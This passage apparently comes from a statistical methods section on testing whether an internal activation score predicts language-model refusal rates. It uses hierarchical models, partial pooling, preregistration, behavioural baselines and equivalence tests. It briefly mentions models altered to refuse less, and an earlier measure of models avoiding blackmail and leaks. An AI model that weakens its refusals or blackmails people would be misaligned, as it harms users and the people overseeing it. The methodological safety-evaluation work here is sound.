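A hierarchical model can handle prompt noise, family differences and capability in one analysis. It describes both the results on individual prompts and the differences between models. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) uses this kind of structure for ordinary evaluations, with replies grouped within prompts and prompts grouped within each combination of model and task.

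For the refusal question, one version has three parts. The first describes the chance that model $i$ refuses prompt $j$:

$$\log\frac{p_{ij}}{1-p_{ij}} = a_i + d_j + u_{ij}$$

Here $a_i$ is the model's general tendency to refuse, $d_j$ is how strongly the prompt invites refusal from every model, and $u_{ij}$ is this model's particular reaction to this prompt. The second part does the same for the internal score:

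$$s_{ij} = m_i + e_j + v_{ij}$$

where $m_i$ is the model's average signal. The third part connects the models' averages:

$$a_i = f_{\text{family}(i)} + \beta\,(m_i - \bar m_{\text{family}(i)}) + \gamma\, c_i + w_i$$

The family effect $f$ accounts for differences between families, $c_i$ is capability, and $w_i$ is what remains unexplained. The coefficient $\beta$ measures whether models with a stronger signal than others in their family refuse more at the same capability.

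The analysis should allow $u_{ij}$ and $v_{ij}$ to be correlated. The prompt-level claim is about this correlation, which can be estimated precisely from thousands of prompts. It should be estimated separately from $\beta$ so that the large number of prompts doesn't make the cross-model claim look well supported when there are data from only a few models. Separating $u_{ij}$ from chance variation requires several sampled replies per prompt.

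The main practical advantage is partial pooling, which pulls imprecise estimates towards the average of similar models. In a simplified example, suppose related models refuse 85% of requests on average, with a true standard deviation of 15 points, and one model refuses 14 of 20 prompts (70%). The sampling variance of that rate is about 105 square points, compared with 225 between models, so the observed rate gets a weight of 225 / 330 and the estimate moves to about 75%. The estimate for a model tested on 1,000 prompts would hardly move. The uncertainty in each model's average then carries through to $\beta$.

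Related prompts can make this uncertainty look too small. *Correcting Prompt Dependence in LLM Benchmarks* (2025) groups prompts by similarity of meaning, treats the number of groups as unknown, and assumes that a model has the same chance of success on every prompt in a group. In the refusal analysis, adding a group term to $u_{ij}$ would also account for related prompts, without assuming that a model is equally likely to refuse every prompt in a group.

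The Gemma results suggest that $\beta$ may differ between families, so the evaluator should let it vary by family in a hierarchical model. But three families are far too few to estimate how much it varies, so the estimate would depend heavily on the prior distribution that the evaluator assumes. The evaluator can measure this dependence by repeating the analysis with a few reasonable priors. If the conclusion changes, a table of within-family correlations is a more faithful summary of the data.

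### What to decide before running the test

Each choice in the reanalysis changed the answer. The evaluator should write down at least the following before comparing any internal score with any refusal rate:

- Which models to include, how they are related, and which ones someone has altered to refuse less. Altered models belong in a separate analysis.
- The direction, token position, layer and units of the internal score, all chosen on models that are not in the test.
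- The prompts, judge, generation settings and rule for incoherent replies, along with a matching set of harmless prompts.
- The main statistic, such as the within-family Pearson correlation after adjustment for a named capability measure, and whether to rescale each family.
- The smallest correlation that would make the score useful, and the rules for excluding a model.

The number of models needed depends on these choices. A within-family test needs one extra model for each family after the first, so detecting a correlation of 0.5 takes about 31 models from three families or 38 from ten. Adjusting for capability requires one more. Ten families would still be the better design, because the result would depend less on the peculiarities of any one family.

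The record should also have an independent timestamp. Wang and colleagues wrote down their analysis rules before each stage, but they had no such timestamp and planned later stages after seeing earlier results, so they call all their analyses exploratory. In one written prediction, they expected the correlation between capability and avoiding blackmail and leaks to be between −0.20 and +0.25 in the expanded sample, with an interval that excluded the earlier −0.44. The new correlation was −0.16, but its interval still included −0.44, so only half of the prediction held. Without the written prediction, they could easily have reported this as a clear change.

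### A baseline that the score has to beat

A correlation above zero is not enough, because information that is much easier to obtain may predict refusal just as well. In the reanalysis, the model's name alone did so. For unaltered models, reasonable baselines include the parent model's refusal rate and a published capability score.

The most demanding baseline is a short behavioural test. RAS uses activations from 22 harmful prompts per model. An evaluator could instead let the model answer 22 requests drawn at random from the benchmark and count the refusals. If the published ASRs are the true rates and the judge makes no errors, sampling theory predicts that this count would have a correlation with ASR of about 0.98 in absolute value across all 20 models, and about 0.80 across the ten unlabelled ones. Raw alignment reached 0.76 and 0.23, or 0.67 after subtracting family averages. The short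 test requires generating and judging 22 replies, so a fair comparison would give each method the same total time, including calibration.

The internal score could still be useful if it adds information that the short test doesn't provide. To check this, the evaluator can fit two predictors of refusal, one using the baselines alone and one using the baselines plus the internal score. The evaluator fits both with one model family left out, compares their errors on that family, and repeats this for each family. The internal score is most likely to help when models refuse nearly everything in the short test but differ on a harder benchmark.

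### Results that would count against prediction

A non-significant correlation across ten models would not count against the claim, because an interval from −0.75 to +0.47 is compatible with a strong relationship. The evaluator needs an interval that excludes every correlation large enough to be useful, as in an equivalence test. If the smallest useful correlation is 0.5 and the true correlation is zero, about 24 independent models give an 80% chance that the upper end of a one-sided 95% interval falls below 0.5.

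With enough models, the internal score would also fail as a predictor of refusal if the correlation were strong only when altered models were included, or if adding the score to the short behavioural test did not reduce the error on model families left out of the fit. If the correlation held in most families but clearly reversed in others, the score would fail as a general measure, though evaluators could still use it within families where it had worked on new models.
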